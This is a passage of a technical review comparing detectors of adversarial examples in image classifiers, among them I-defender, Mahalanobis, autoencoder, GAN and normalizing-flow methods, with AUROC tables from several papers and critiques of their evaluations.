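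With a two-dimensional Gaussian, the share of clean points beyond a given D² is exp(−D²/2). About 13.5% of clean points are at least as unusual as (2, 0), but only about one in 270,000 is at least as unusual as (0, 0.5). A threshold of D² = 5.99 accepts 95% of clean points, so a detector using it accepts (2, 0) and flags (0, 0.5). A detector based on ordinary distance from the mean would have to flag about 60% of clean points to catch (0, 0.5).

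Kernel density can also rank the two points correctly, but only with a suitable bandwidth. Given plenty of training points and a bandwidth σ of 0.1, it gives (2, 0) about 570 times the density of (0, 0.5). A σ of 1 blurs the estimate so much in the narrow direction that (0, 0.5) gets three times the density of (2, 0). A narrow bandwidth works in two dimensions because a few thousand training points leave few gaps. In hundreds of dimensions, the same number of points is so sparse that a narrow bandwidth gives many clean images almost no density.

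The directions with little spread deserve this care because attacks can leave their clearest traces there, as Li and Li found on ImageNet.

### I-defender's mixture for each class

A single Gaussian per class can be a poor fit. If photographs of airplanes in the sky and airplanes on the ground formed two clusters of activations, one Gaussian would put its peak in the gap between them. Zheng and Hong therefore model the fully connected activations H(x) of each class c with a mixture of K Gaussians:

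p(H(x) | c) = w₁·N(H(x); μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w_K·N(H(x); μ_K, Σ_K).

N is the Gaussian density. Each class has its own means, covariance matrices and weights, and the weights add up to 1.

I-defender fits the mixture with the standard expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, because no formula gives the best mixture directly when the Gaussian each image belongs to is unknown. EM starts from a rough guess and alternates two steps. First, it computes the probability that each training activation came from each Gaussian. Then it recomputes each Gaussian's mean, covariance matrix and weight, counting each activation in proportion to its probability of having come from that Gaussian. For example, an activation that is 80% likely to belong to one Gaussian and 20% likely to belong to another counts 80% towards the first and 20% towards the second. Repeating these steps never lowers the likelihood of the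 training data, but the algorithm can settle on a mixture that is not the best one.

I-defender computes the density of a new image's activations under the mixture for the predicted class and flags the image if the density is below that class's threshold. Each class needs its own threshold because densities depend on how tightly the class clusters. Halving the spread of a 512-dimensional Gaussian in every direction multiplies its peak density by 2⁵¹². A single threshold could therefore flag most of the clean images in a loosely clustered class. I-defender sets each threshold from clean training images alone, so it is a clean-only detector.

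### I-defender against a model of the images

Zheng and Hong first compared I-defender with a detector that models the images themselves. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, use a generative adversarial network, whose generator G turns a vector z of random numbers into an image. To check an image x, the detector searches for the vector z* whose generated image is closest to x, and flags x if

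‖G(z*) − x‖² ≥ θ,

where θ is the threshold. The search follows the gradient downhill from several random starting points, because a single search can get stuck on a poor match.

In this comparison, the attacker didn't know about the detector and didn't have the classifier, so they computed FGSM images on a substitute network and sent them to the real one. The datasets were MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

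| FGSM ε | MNIST, Defense-GAN | MNIST, I-defender | Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN | Fashion-MNIST, I-defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.4 | 96.4 | 77.5 | 93.0 |
| 0.2 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 94.0 | 97.2 |
| 0.3 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |

The detectors perform about equally well on large perturbations, but I-defender does much better on small ones. Samangouei and colleagues report that very small perturbations are hard to detect at low false positive rates. Their method also needs much more computation than I-defender. On Fashion-MNIST with ε = 0.3, a search with one starting point and 100 steps gave an AUROC of 79.4%. Using ten starting points with 800 steps each raised it to 98.7%, but required 8,000 gradient steps per image. I-defender needs one pass through the classifier and one evaluation of a mixture.

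Zheng and Hong attribute I-defender's advantage over Defense-GAN at small ε to the growth of perturbations from layer to layer. That may be right, but the experiment can't confirm it, because I-defender also checks the activations against the predicted class, while Defense-GAN's detector doesn't use the classifier. An altered shirt that the classifier labels a coat may still fit a model of clothing images well. Zheng and Hong say that they model only fully connected hidden layers, but the classifier they list for this test has two convolutional layers followed directly by the output layer, so it is unclear which activations they used.

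### I-defender against detectors trained on attacks

On CIFAR-10, Zheng and Hong compared I-defender with two detectors trained on adversarial examples: SafetyNet and the small detector network of Metzen and colleagues. The latter is trained on every training image and an adversarial copy of it, while the classifier's weights stay fixed.

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, start from the hypothesis that attacks produce unusual patterns of activity in the later layers. They round each unit's output to one of two or four levels, which turns an activation into a code c. A support vector machine, a classifier that compares new points with stored examples, then computes

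f(c) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b.

This sum resembles Feinman and colleagues' kernel density, except that yᵢ is +1 if the stored code cᵢ came from a natural image and −1 if it came from an adversarial one, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. The sum therefore rises with closeness to natural images and falls with closeness to known attacks.

Both detectors were trained on a strong version of BIM. The attacker in the test had full knowledge of the classifier but didn't know about the detector. In the table, the percentage after each attack is the classifier's accuracy under that attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. SafetyNet's figures are for codes with four levels, and I-defender's are for thresholds that keep 95% of training images.

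| Attack | SafetyNet | Metzen and colleagues | I-defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM (13%), the training attack | 92.5 | 98.2 | 81.3 |
| BIM, L2 version (11%) | 93.9 | 98.7 | 79.4 |
| BIM (30%) | 76.7 | 49.3 | 78.7 |
| FGSM (28%) | 74.5 | 69.0 | 87.5 |
| FGSM (46%) | 60.9 | 49.3 | 85.0 |
| DeepFool (25%) | 86.6 | 49.3 | 87.6 |

I-defender does clearly worse than the other detectors on the training attack and its L2 version, but clearly better on FGSM. On DeepFool and the weaker BIM, it scores far higher than Metzen and colleagues' detector but only one or two points higher than SafetyNet. Its scores also vary much less, from 78.7 to 87.6. A defender who was sure of facing strong BIM would do better with either of the other detectors.

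Zheng and Hong call these figures AUC, but Lu and colleagues plotted the accuracy of their detectors on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. For I-defender, the two readings agree. A detector with one fixed threshold has a single point on its curve, and joining that point to the two corners gives an area of

(TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2,

which is also its accuracy on a balanced test. These figures shouldn't be compared directly with an AUROC that covers all thresholds.

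The formula also gives a lower bound on I-defender's false positive rate. I-defender's score on DeepFool rises from 87.6 to 90.7 when its thresholds keep 99% of training images instead of 95%. Looser thresholds can't catch more attacks, so the false positive rate must fall by at least 6.1 points to produce this gain, compared with only 4 points on the training images. I-defender must therefore flag more than 6% of new clean images at the 95% setting, though the thresholds were chosen to flag 5%.

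Lu and colleagues found that attacks were easier to detect when the classifier gave the wrong label with high confidence, because those images tended to produce more abnormal activations. This helps explain why DeepFool is hard to detect, since the classifier labels its images with low confidence. DeepFool was also harder to detect when the classifier had more classes, as on ImageNet. They suggest that with many classes the attack can exploit small local errors without creating strange activations. When they required DeepFool to produce a label outside the classifier's original top five, it became much weaker.

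I-defender only partly fits this pattern. BIM usually produces confident mistakes, yet I-defender scored lower on BIM than on FGSM or DeepFool. In Feinman and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, BIM run well past the boundary lowered the density more often than any other attack. The two experiments used different networks, layers and attack strengths, and neither paper explains the difference.

### Attackers with a substitute network

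To test I-defender against a transfer attacker, Zheng and Hong trained two networks of the same design independently and fitted the detector to each. They computed the attack on one network and used it against the other. The attacker looks for an image that maximises

J(x, y) + α · R(x) · max_{k≠y} log p(H(x) | k).

J is the classifier's loss for the true class y. R(x) is 1 if I-defender would reject the image under every class other than y, and 0 otherwise. The second part, weighted by the constant α, therefore applies only while the image would be flagged, and it pushes the activations towards the wrong class they fit best.

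On CIFAR-10 with α = 1, I-defender's AUROC on the second network was 83.9% against BIM, 85.6% against its L2 version and 94.5% against FGSM. Raising α from 0.001 to 1 changed these scores by less than two points. The same BIM images were much harder to detect on the network the attacker had used to compute them. Using a deeper network as the target made little difference.

Zheng and Hong say the gap arises because two separately trained networks can have very different activation spaces. One reason is that the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their connections leaves every prediction unchanged but swaps two coordinates of the activation. An image can therefore have features that mislead both networks, while its activations match a clean cluster in only one of them.

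The attacks on ImageNet were weak, although the detection results there look stronger. With α = 1, I-defender had an AUROC of 97.2% against BIM and 93.8% against the L2 version, but these attacks reduced the second network's accuracy only from 71.0% to 62.6% and 59.0%, respectively. FGSM left accuracy almost unchanged at 70.9%, and the AUROC against it was 62.6%. If these scores count every altered image, most of the altered images that I-defender caught did not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

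Zheng and Hong credit I-defender with making the attack harder, since an attack can easily reduce an undefended network's accuracy to about 10%. However, an attack computed on a substitute network is often weaker even without a detector, so it is difficult to separate I-defender's effect from that of using a substitute.

### One shape for every class

A mixture with full covariance matrices needs a lot of data. The ResNet that Lee and colleagues use has 512 penultimate units, so each covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. In a 512-dimensional space, 500 vectors have zero variance in some directions, so their covariance matrix has no inverse and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

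Lee and colleagues avoid this by sharing one matrix between all classes. They compute the mean activation μ_c of each class, subtract from each training activation the mean of its own class, and estimate Σ from all the differences together:

Σ = (1/N) · Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − μ_cᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − μ_cᵢ)ᵀ.

Here f(xᵢ) is the activation of image i, cᵢ is its class, N is the total number of training images, and the Σ with the subscript i is a sum. On CIFAR-100, the estimate now draws on all 50,000 images. The confidence score of a new image is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

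M(x) = max_c [−(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)].

A low M suggests an attack. All classes have the same shape, so a given distance from the class mean corresponds to the same density in every class, and one threshold works for all of them.

The score M uses the nearest class, whereas the kernel density and I-defender use the predicted class. This matters if an attack changes the predicted label but leaves the activation typical of the true class. The nearest class may then still be the true one, in which case M misses the attack. Comparing the activation with the predicted class could detect the mismatch.

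### Does a softmax classifier imply Gaussian activations?

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussians through a link with softmax. Suppose that the activations of each class do follow a Gaussian with a shared covariance matrix, and that class c makes up a share β_c of the data. The logarithm of the density times the share is then

−½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c + constant.

The first term and the constant are the same for every class, so they cancel when Bayes' rule turns these values into class probabilities. The probabilities are then a softmax over linear scores, with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c and offsets −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c. A network's final layer has the same form. From this, Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network's activations "might also follow" such Gaussians.

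The caution is necessary because many distributions other than Gaussians with a shared covariance matrix also lead to a softmax. Any factor that depends on f and is common to all classes cancels in the same way as the first term. The detector needs this common factor, because it is a large part of what distinguishes typical activations from unusual ones.

For example, if there is one unit and two equally common classes with means −1 and 1 and variance 1, the log-odds of the second class are 2f. At f = 1, the centre of the second class, the classifier is 88% confident. At f = 10, it puts the chance of error at about two in a billion. But f = 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearest mean, so a Gaussian detector would flag it. Training the classifier gives no direct guarantee about how often clean images reach f = 10.

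As evidence for the Gaussians, Lee and colleagues assigned test images to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance and found that this was about as accurate as softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This shows that the class means and the shared matrix separate the classes well, but it doesn't test whether the activations are Gaussian, because comparing distances between classes cancels the term they have in common. Their detection results are better support. When they used images from another dataset as the abnormal inputs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from CIFAR-10 images better than Euclidean distance or softmax confidence did.

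Another option is to train the network so that its activations really are close to Gaussian. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification*, point out that kernel density and I-defender only fit a model after the classifier has finished training. They replace the usual loss with

classification loss + λ · (1/K) · Σᵢ Σₖ ‖f(xᵢ) − μₖ‖²,

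where K is the number of classes and each class is a round Gaussian with unit variance. The classification loss alone would let an activation lie far from every mean, so long as its own class's mean was the closest. The second term pulls activations in towards the means. Wan and colleagues derived it from a lower bound on the likelihood, because maximising the likelihood directly made the activations either collapse to a point or grow without limit. On an MNIST network with two-dimensional activations, FGSM images then fell in regions of extremely low density. The drawback is that the defender has to retrain the classifier, whereas the other detectors work with an existing one.

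### Adjusting the input and combining layers

Lee and colleagues improve the basic score in two ways. Before scoring an image, they move each pixel value a small step s in the direction that raises the score:

x̂ = x + s · sign(∇ₓM(x)).

This adjustment works like FGSM, but it makes the image look more typical instead of changing its label. It helps if it raises the scores of clean images more than those of abnormal ones, which should be checked by experiment.

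They also compute the score at the end of each block of layers, with separate means and a separate covariance matrix for each. To keep the matrices small, they first average each convolutional feature over all positions in the image. The final score is a weighted sum,

α₁M₁(x) + α₂M₂(x) + … + α_L M_L(x),

because earlier layers sometimes separate clean and abnormal images better than the last one does.

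Their test used CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and SVHN as the abnormal data. At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the basic detector caught 54.5% of SVHN images. Adjusting the input raised this to 92.3%, combining layers without the adjustment raised it to 91.5%, and doing both raised it to 96.4%. Only the basic detector needs no abnormal images for tuning. The test included no attacks, so the gains may differ for adversarial examples.

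### How well the Mahalanobis detector catches attacks

To detect adversarial examples, Lee and colleagues set aside 10% of the test images and made adversarial and noisy copies of them. They used this set to choose the step size s and to fit the layer weights by logistic regression, then tested the detector on the remaining images. They fitted the Gaussians only to clean training images, but the full method still requires attacks for training, because the weights that combine the Gaussians' scores are fitted using adversarial examples.

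They compared it with two others, which they tuned in the same way. One combined kernel density with softmax confidence. The other used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), the method that Ma and colleagues proposed. LID looks at the distances r₁, …, r_k from an activation to its k nearest neighbours in a small sample of clean images, and estimates

LID = −[(1/k) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹.

If the neighbours fill a d-dimensional region evenly, the estimate is close to d. Ma and colleagues found that the estimate tends to be higher for adversarial activations. The table shows the AUROC in per cent for ResNet on CIFAR-10 when the attacker does not know about the detector. In the first three columns of scores, each detector was tuned on the same attack it was tested on.

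| Attack | Kernel density and confidence | LID | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, tuned on FGSM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| BIM | 82.3 | 96.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| DeepFool | 81.1 | 88.5 | 91.6 | 78.1 |
| C&W | 55.9 | 82.2 | 95.8 | 93.9 |

The Mahalanobis detector is the best of the three on every attack. The last column, where its weights and step size are tuned on FGSM images, is a fairer guide to how it would handle an attack the defender had not anticipated. BIM and C&W remain easy to detect in this setting, but the AUROC on DeepFool drops from 91.6% to 78.1%. The size of the drop depends heavily on the network and the data. With ResNet on SVHN, the score on DeepFool drops from 95.7% to 72.2%, while with DenseNet on CIFAR-10 it doesn't drop at all. The Gaussians are the same in both columns, so the loss comes from the weights and the step size. Since tuning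 these still requires FGSM images, the last column doesn't show how the detector would perform if it were built from clean images alone.

Weights learned on one attack can do much worse than this on another. When Lee and colleagues tuned the combination of kernel density and confidence on FGSM, its AUROC on BIM was 16.2% with ResNet and 3.1% with DenseNet, both on CIFAR-10. An AUROC this far below 50% means that the detector usually rated BIM images as safer than clean ones. Ma and colleagues had seen the same failure in a detector that used the dropout score. After training on a one-step attack, its AUROC was 2.7% on BIM images pushed well past the decision boundary. They suggest that the network's outputs vary even less on those images than on clean ones, so a rule that treats high variance as a sign of attack rates them as safer.

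Results for the same method also vary widely between papers. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues measured an AUROC for LID of 82.4% against the one-step attack and 98.9% against C&W. Lee and colleagues found the reverse order, with 99.7% against FGSM, a one-step attack, and 82.2% against C&W. Ma and colleagues used a 12-layer network with 84.6% accuracy, while Lee and colleagues used a ResNet with 93.7% accuracy. The attack settings differed too. An AUROC against C&W is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the network and how much the attack changed the images.

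In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021) retested the Mahalanobis detector in all 24 of Lee and colleagues' combinations of network, dataset and attack. They compared it with LID and with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the clean activations without assuming they are Gaussian. The support vector machine had the highest AUROC of the three in 12 of the 24 settings. A substantial number of images were caught by either the support vector machine or the Mahalanobis detector but not by both.

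Craighero and colleagues then combined all three detectors with logistic regression. The combination had the best AUROC in 22 settings, including one tie, and helped most on DeepFool and C&W. When they tuned everything on FGSM alone, detection got worse on the other attacks, but either the combination or the support vector machine still came first in almost every setting. The activations evidently contain signs of an attack that one Gaussian per class misses.

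## Do neural generative models of activations detect more?

A Gaussian fits activations well only if they form a single rounded cloud. Suppose the clean activations of two units form a thin ring of radius 1 around (0, 0). Their mean is in the empty middle of the ring, and each unit has a variance of ½. Every clean activation has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2, while the middle has a distance of 0. A detector built on this Gaussian would rate an activation in the middle as more typical than any clean one.

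Activations can also be skewed. Many layers replace negative numbers with zero, so a unit may output values near zero for most images and large values for a few. A Gaussian is symmetric about its mean, so it assigns probability to negative values that never occur and too little to large ones. A mixture of Gaussians can approximate such shapes, but it may need very many components when there are hundreds of dimensions.

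Neural generative models can learn curved and skewed shapes directly. They take longer to fit than a Gaussian, and their scores for points far from the training data are harder to predict.

### An autoencoder for each block of layers

Wójcik and colleagues fit a separate autoencoder to the activations at the end of each block in a ResNet or DenseNet. An encoder compresses the activation z to a code of 64 numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild z from the code. Training uses only clean images and leaves the classifier unchanged. The reconstruction error is

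‖z − dec(enc(z))‖².

In the ring example, an autoencoder could store each point's angle as a single number. It would reconstruct points on the ring almost perfectly, but it would reconstruct the center as some point on the ring, with an error of 1.

Wójcik and colleagues use Wasserstein autoencoders, whose training also penalises any difference between the distribution of the codes and a chosen distribution, typically a Gaussian. Clean images then rarely have long codes, so the length of the code, called the latent norm, provides a second score. DenseNet has four autoencoders, so each image gets eight scores.

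The clean-only version of the detector passes these scores to an Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the clean data at random values of randomly chosen scores. A point that is isolated after only a few splits counts as unusual. The attack-trained version instead uses a support vector machine trained on a tenth of the test images and their noisy and adversarial copies. Its inputs are the full 64-number codes, without the reconstruction error.

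### Movement off the manifold and along it

The two scores correspond to two ways in which an activation can become unusual. If clean activations lie on a curved sheet, or manifold, an attack can push an activation off the sheet, or along it to a place where clean images are rare. For a perturbation of size ε, we can write the activation as

z(ε) = m(ε) + r(ε),

where m is the nearest point on the manifold and r is the gap between that point and z, at right angles to the manifold. The reconstruction error estimates the squared length of r, and the latent norm indicates how unusual m is.

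Wójcik and colleagues hypothesised that the reconstruction error r matters more than the latent norm. To test this, they trained detectors on clean examples only, each using one kind of score, for two networks, three datasets and five attacks. The reconstruction error gave the higher AUROC in 27 of the 30 combinations. Against DeepFool on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, it reached 83.2%, while the latent norm reached 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing, and using both gave 78.2%. The latent norm did clearly better only against PGD on ResNet, with 76.7% versus 58.0% on CIFAR-100. When the detectors could also train on attacks, the reconstruction error did better in 22 of the 30 comparisons.

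The reconstruction error is usually the better score, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that activations move mostly off the manifold. The latent norm detects movement along the manifold only if the code changes length. If the codes follow a standard Gaussian in 64 dimensions, about 95% of them have a length between 6.6 and 9.4, so they lie close to the surface of a sphere. An attack could move a code around this sphere, from a region typical of birds to one typical of airplanes, without changing its length. The detector would accept the result because neither score uses the predicted class.

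### Results with attack examples

The table compares the AUROC (%) of the attack-trained autoencoder detector with that of Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector. For each result, both detectors were trained on the attack used to test them. The table omits FGSM and BIM, on which both detectors scored at least 96.9%.

| Network and data | DeepFool, Mahalanobis | DeepFool, autoencoders | C&W, Mahalanobis | C&W, autoencoders | PGD, Mahalanobis | PGD, autoencoders |
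|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 83.4 | 91.4 | 87.3 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 99.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.6 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 96.4 | 79.2 | 96.6 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 95.1 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.6 | 86.4 | 95.8 | 95.0 | 89.8 | 97.4 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 85.3 | 78.0 | 91.8 | 96.4 | 91.1 | 98.1 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 95.7 | 95.5 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 92.2 | 97.4 |

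Counting FGSM and BIM, the autoencoders do better in 26 of 30 comparisons. All four exceptions are on ResNet, and three involve DeepFool. The long codes seem to be part of the problem there. When Wójcik and colleagues gave the support vector machine only the two scores per layer, its AUROC on DeepFool rose from 86.4% to 91.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.0% to 85.0% on CIFAR-100, almost level with the Mahalanobis detector. On DenseNet, the same change made detection of DeepFool worse.

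The advantage mostly disappears when the detector hasn't been trained on the attack. When the autoencoders and the Mahalanobis detector were both trained on FGSM alone, the autoencoders did better in only 8 of 18 comparisons on BIM, DeepFool and C&W. On DeepFool, their AUROC for a CIFAR-10 ResNet fell to 70.8%, compared with 78.1% for the Mahalanobis detector.

### Results from clean images alone

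These are the AUROCs of the clean-only version, which uses both scores from each layer.

| Network and data | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | C&W | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 78.4 | 97.5 | 65.3 | 68.2 | 94.2 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 61.9 | 62.3 | 87.2 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 96.5 | 94.1 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 93.7 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 97.2 | 94.9 | 78.2 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
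| ResNet, SVHN | 98.9 | 95.5 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 83.6 |

The clean-only version is the fairer test of the generative idea, which is that a model of ordinary activations will assign low probability to attacks. It detects attacks only by how far an activation departs from those of clean images. The attack-trained version can succeed even if the idea is false, because its encoder only has to preserve some trace of the attack, which the support vector machine then learns to recognise from labelled examples. On a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the AUROC against C&W is 97.8% with attack examples in training and 68.2% without them.

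Wójcik and colleagues compared the clean-only version with odds-testing, which adds random noise to an image 256 times and measures how the logits shift. The autoencoders did better on every attack except PGD, where odds-testing scored between 93.7% and 99.3%. The autoencoders detected PGD better when it ran for more iterations. Wójcik and colleagues don't explain why, but PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so extra iterations may move the activations further from ordinary ones.

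Lee and colleagues had no version of their detector trained entirely on clean data, so we can't tell from these results whether an autoencoder detects adversarial examples better than a Gaussian when neither is trained on attacks.

### A GAN against Gaussians, without attack examples

Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, did make such a comparison. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, which estimates the probability D(z) that an input is real rather than generated. In the variant they chose, the discriminator also estimates the probability p(c | z) of each class c. If the classifier assigns class ĉ to an image, the detector computes

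S = log D(z) + log p(ĉ | z)

and flags the image if S is low. The input z can be the image itself or an activation. For their test on activations, they used the output of the first convolutional layer.

Wang and colleagues measured the area under the detection curve only for false positive rates below 20%. Dividing that area by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over this range. Random guessing would average 10%. The table shows this average as a percentage for a CIFAR-10 ResNet and an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. The high-confidence C&W attack continues until the classifier gives the wrong class a probability above 90%.

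| Detector | C&W, high confidence | C&W, low confidence | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, penultimate layer | 26.7 | 29.2 | 82.1 |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | 52.1 | 56.3 | 89.2 |
| Gaussian mixtures, several layers | 79.7 | 80.1 | 89.1 |
| GAN, first-layer activations | 90.3 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| GAN, images | 94.1 | 95.0 | 91.0 |

The GAN fitted to activations does much better than the Gaussian methods on C&W, but slightly worse than two of them on FGSM. It has no consistent advantage on MNIST.

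It is hard to tell how much of the gain on C&W comes from the GAN's flexibility, because the GAN models the first layer and the Mahalanobis detector models the last hidden one. Gaussian mixtures over several layers close most of the gap. The second term of S also makes the discriminator a second classifier. An attack computed on the original classifier may not fool the discriminator, and the detector can then catch the disagreement between the two classifiers even if D(z) looks normal.

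The GAN also worked slightly better on images than on activations, which doesn't fit the argument that attacks stand out more inside the network. Wang and colleagues also tried the generator's reconstruction error on images. On CIFAR-10 it did no better than guessing, because the generator couldn't reconstruct clean images accurately either.

### Normalizing flows and the change of variables

An autoencoder and a GAN give substitutes for density, while a normalizing flow gives the density itself. A flow is an invertible function f, trained so that f(z) follows a standard Gaussian when z comes from clean data. The density of z then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

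log p(z) = log N(f(z); 0, I) + log |det J(z)|.

N is the Gaussian density, and J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. The first term measures how typical the transformed point is. The second term accounts for how f stretches space. Where f spreads points out, the original points were closer together, so their density was higher.

Suppose a unit's activation a is always positive and ln a follows a standard Gaussian on clean images. The perfect flow is then f(a) = ln a, with derivative 1/a. Only about one clean image in 53 gives a value above 8, and only one in 730 gives a value below 0.05. Yet the density at 0.05 is about 16 times the density at 8, because the rare small values lie in a very narrow interval. A detector that uses the full density therefore gives 8 the higher anomaly score, whereas one that uses only the distance of f(a) from zero gives 0.05 the higher score, since ln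 0.05 is −3.0 and ln 8 is 2.1. Both detectors use the same perfect flow, so which one is better depends on where attacks put the activations.

For a vector with hundreds of entries, the determinant is expensive to compute unless f has a special form. Flows therefore often use coupling blocks, which split the vector into halves u₁ and u₂ and compute

v₁ = u₁ and v₂ = u₂ · exp(s(u₁)) + t(u₁),

entry by entry. Here s and t can be any neural networks. The block is easy to reverse because u₁ survives unchanged, so s and t can be computed again and their effect undone. The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the entries of s(u₁). Reordering the entries between blocks ensures that all of them get transformed.

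### A Gaussian with a learned correction

*Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection* (Zisselman and Tamar, 2020) shows that a flow can also start from the Gaussian that Lee and colleagues use. If f is linear, with f(z) = A⁻¹(z − b), the flow describes a Gaussian with mean b and covariance AAᵀ. Maximising the likelihood sets b and AAᵀ to the mean and covariance of the data. The squared length of f(z) is then the squared Mahalanobis distance from b.

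Zisselman and Tamar calculate this linear step from the training data, freeze it, and add ten coupling blocks. At first s and t output zero, so the blocks change nothing and the model is exactly the Gaussian. Training then adjusts the blocks until the likelihood of held-out images stops improving. All classes share the linear step, as in the Mahalanobis detector, but each class has its own coupling blocks at each layer.

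They tested the residual flow on unfamiliar images and used FGSM images only for tuning. The most striking result was for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with unfamiliar images from LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes. With layer weights tuned on FGSM images, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 66.2%. The residual flow raised this to 82.0%, or 87.2% when it also adjusted each image before scoring it. At a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images, detection rose from 38.4% to 70.4%.

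Much of this gap comes from the tuning rather than the Gaussian's shape. When Zisselman and Tamar tuned the Mahalanobis detector on LSUN images instead of FGSM examples, its AUROC was 98.2%, and the flow raised it only to 99.1%. The flow did worse than the Gaussian in a few settings. On house numbers from SVHN, with the same ResNet and FGSM tuning, the flow lowered the AUROC from 93.2% to 90.7% without the image adjustment, but raised it to 95.1% with the adjustment.

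Starting from the Gaussian seems to matter as much as the flow's flexibility. On the first layer of the CIFAR-100 ResNet, with small ImageNet photographs as the unfamiliar images, the residual flow scored 98.4%, while an ordinary flow scored 97.0%, the same as the Gaussian. The ordinary flow's score also rose erratically during training, which made it hard to know when to stop.

### A flow that has to detect attacks

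von Baußnern, Otterbach and colleagues (2021), in *DAAIN*, tested a flow on both attacks and unfamiliar conditions. Their target was a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, trained on the street scenes of the Cityscapes dataset. Such a network has far too many activations to model them all. They scaled every layer's activations up to the size of the image and read off values at fixed positions, which were random but evenly spaced. This left 262 or 1,784 numbers per image, depending on the spacing. They argue that keeping the positions secret makes the detector harder to attack.

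After training on clean images, the flow did not give lower likelihoods to attacks or unfamiliar inputs, so a threshold on likelihood did not detect them. However, the likelihood distributions did differ between kinds of input. Von Baußnern and colleagues therefore scored the transformed vector f(z) directly instead of using the likelihood. Their best score used histograms to estimate the probability of each entry of f(z) separately, then summed the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Averaged over all inputs, the AUROC was 72.3% for this score, 67.3% for the squared length of f(z) and 56.7% for the Mahalanobis distance.

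| Altered input | Kind | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | unfamiliar | 100.0 |
| Image upside down | unfamiliar | 100.0 |
| Frost | unfamiliar | 85.0 |
| Changed colours | unfamiliar | 66.7 |
| One-step FGSM towards "road" | attack | 84.8 |
| Iterated FGSM, untargeted | attack | 57.4 |
| One fixed pattern for all images | attack | 56.8 |
| Iterated FGSM towards "person" | attack | 51.7 |

Von Baußnern and colleagues chose the best configuration separately for each row, so even these figures are optimistic. Three of the four attacks were close to undetectable, although the attacker knew only the segmentation network and did not try to evade the detector. The one attack the flow detected used twice the perturbation budget of the iterated ones. Fog and upside-down images change the whole scene, so good results on them are weak evidence about attacks that change almost nothing visible.

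### Why a better likelihood may not help

Training a flow maximises the average log-likelihood of clean data, while detection depends on whether the model gives clean data a higher likelihood than attacks. Suppose one model gives clean activations an average log-likelihood of −100 and adversarial ones −120, and another gives them −50 and −45. The second model fits the clean data far better, but on average it gives the attacks a higher likelihood than the clean data. Training doesn't penalise this because the training set contains no attacks.

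In high dimensions, a density can also be highest where there are no data. For a standard Gaussian in 512 dimensions, the density at the mean is about e²⁵⁶ times the density at a typical point, yet almost every point has a squared distance from the mean between about 450 and 580. An activation at the mean would be extremely unusual, but a detector that flags only low densities would score it as the least suspicious. Such a detector could therefore miss an attack that leaves activations closer to the centre of the wrong class than real examples are.

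Flows fitted to images can fail in practice, as diffusion models of pixels do. In one experiment in *InFlow* (Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2021), a flow trained on photographs of faces assigned higher likelihoods to images from other datasets.

Kumar and colleagues propose adding a statistical test that compares compressed versions of new images with those of training images. If the new images fail the test, the flow's coupling blocks switch off and the images receive a low likelihood. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, the method detected SVHN perfectly but reached an AUROC of only 55.6% on small ImageNet photographs. The improvement comes from the added test, so it doesn't show that the flow's own density had become more reliable.

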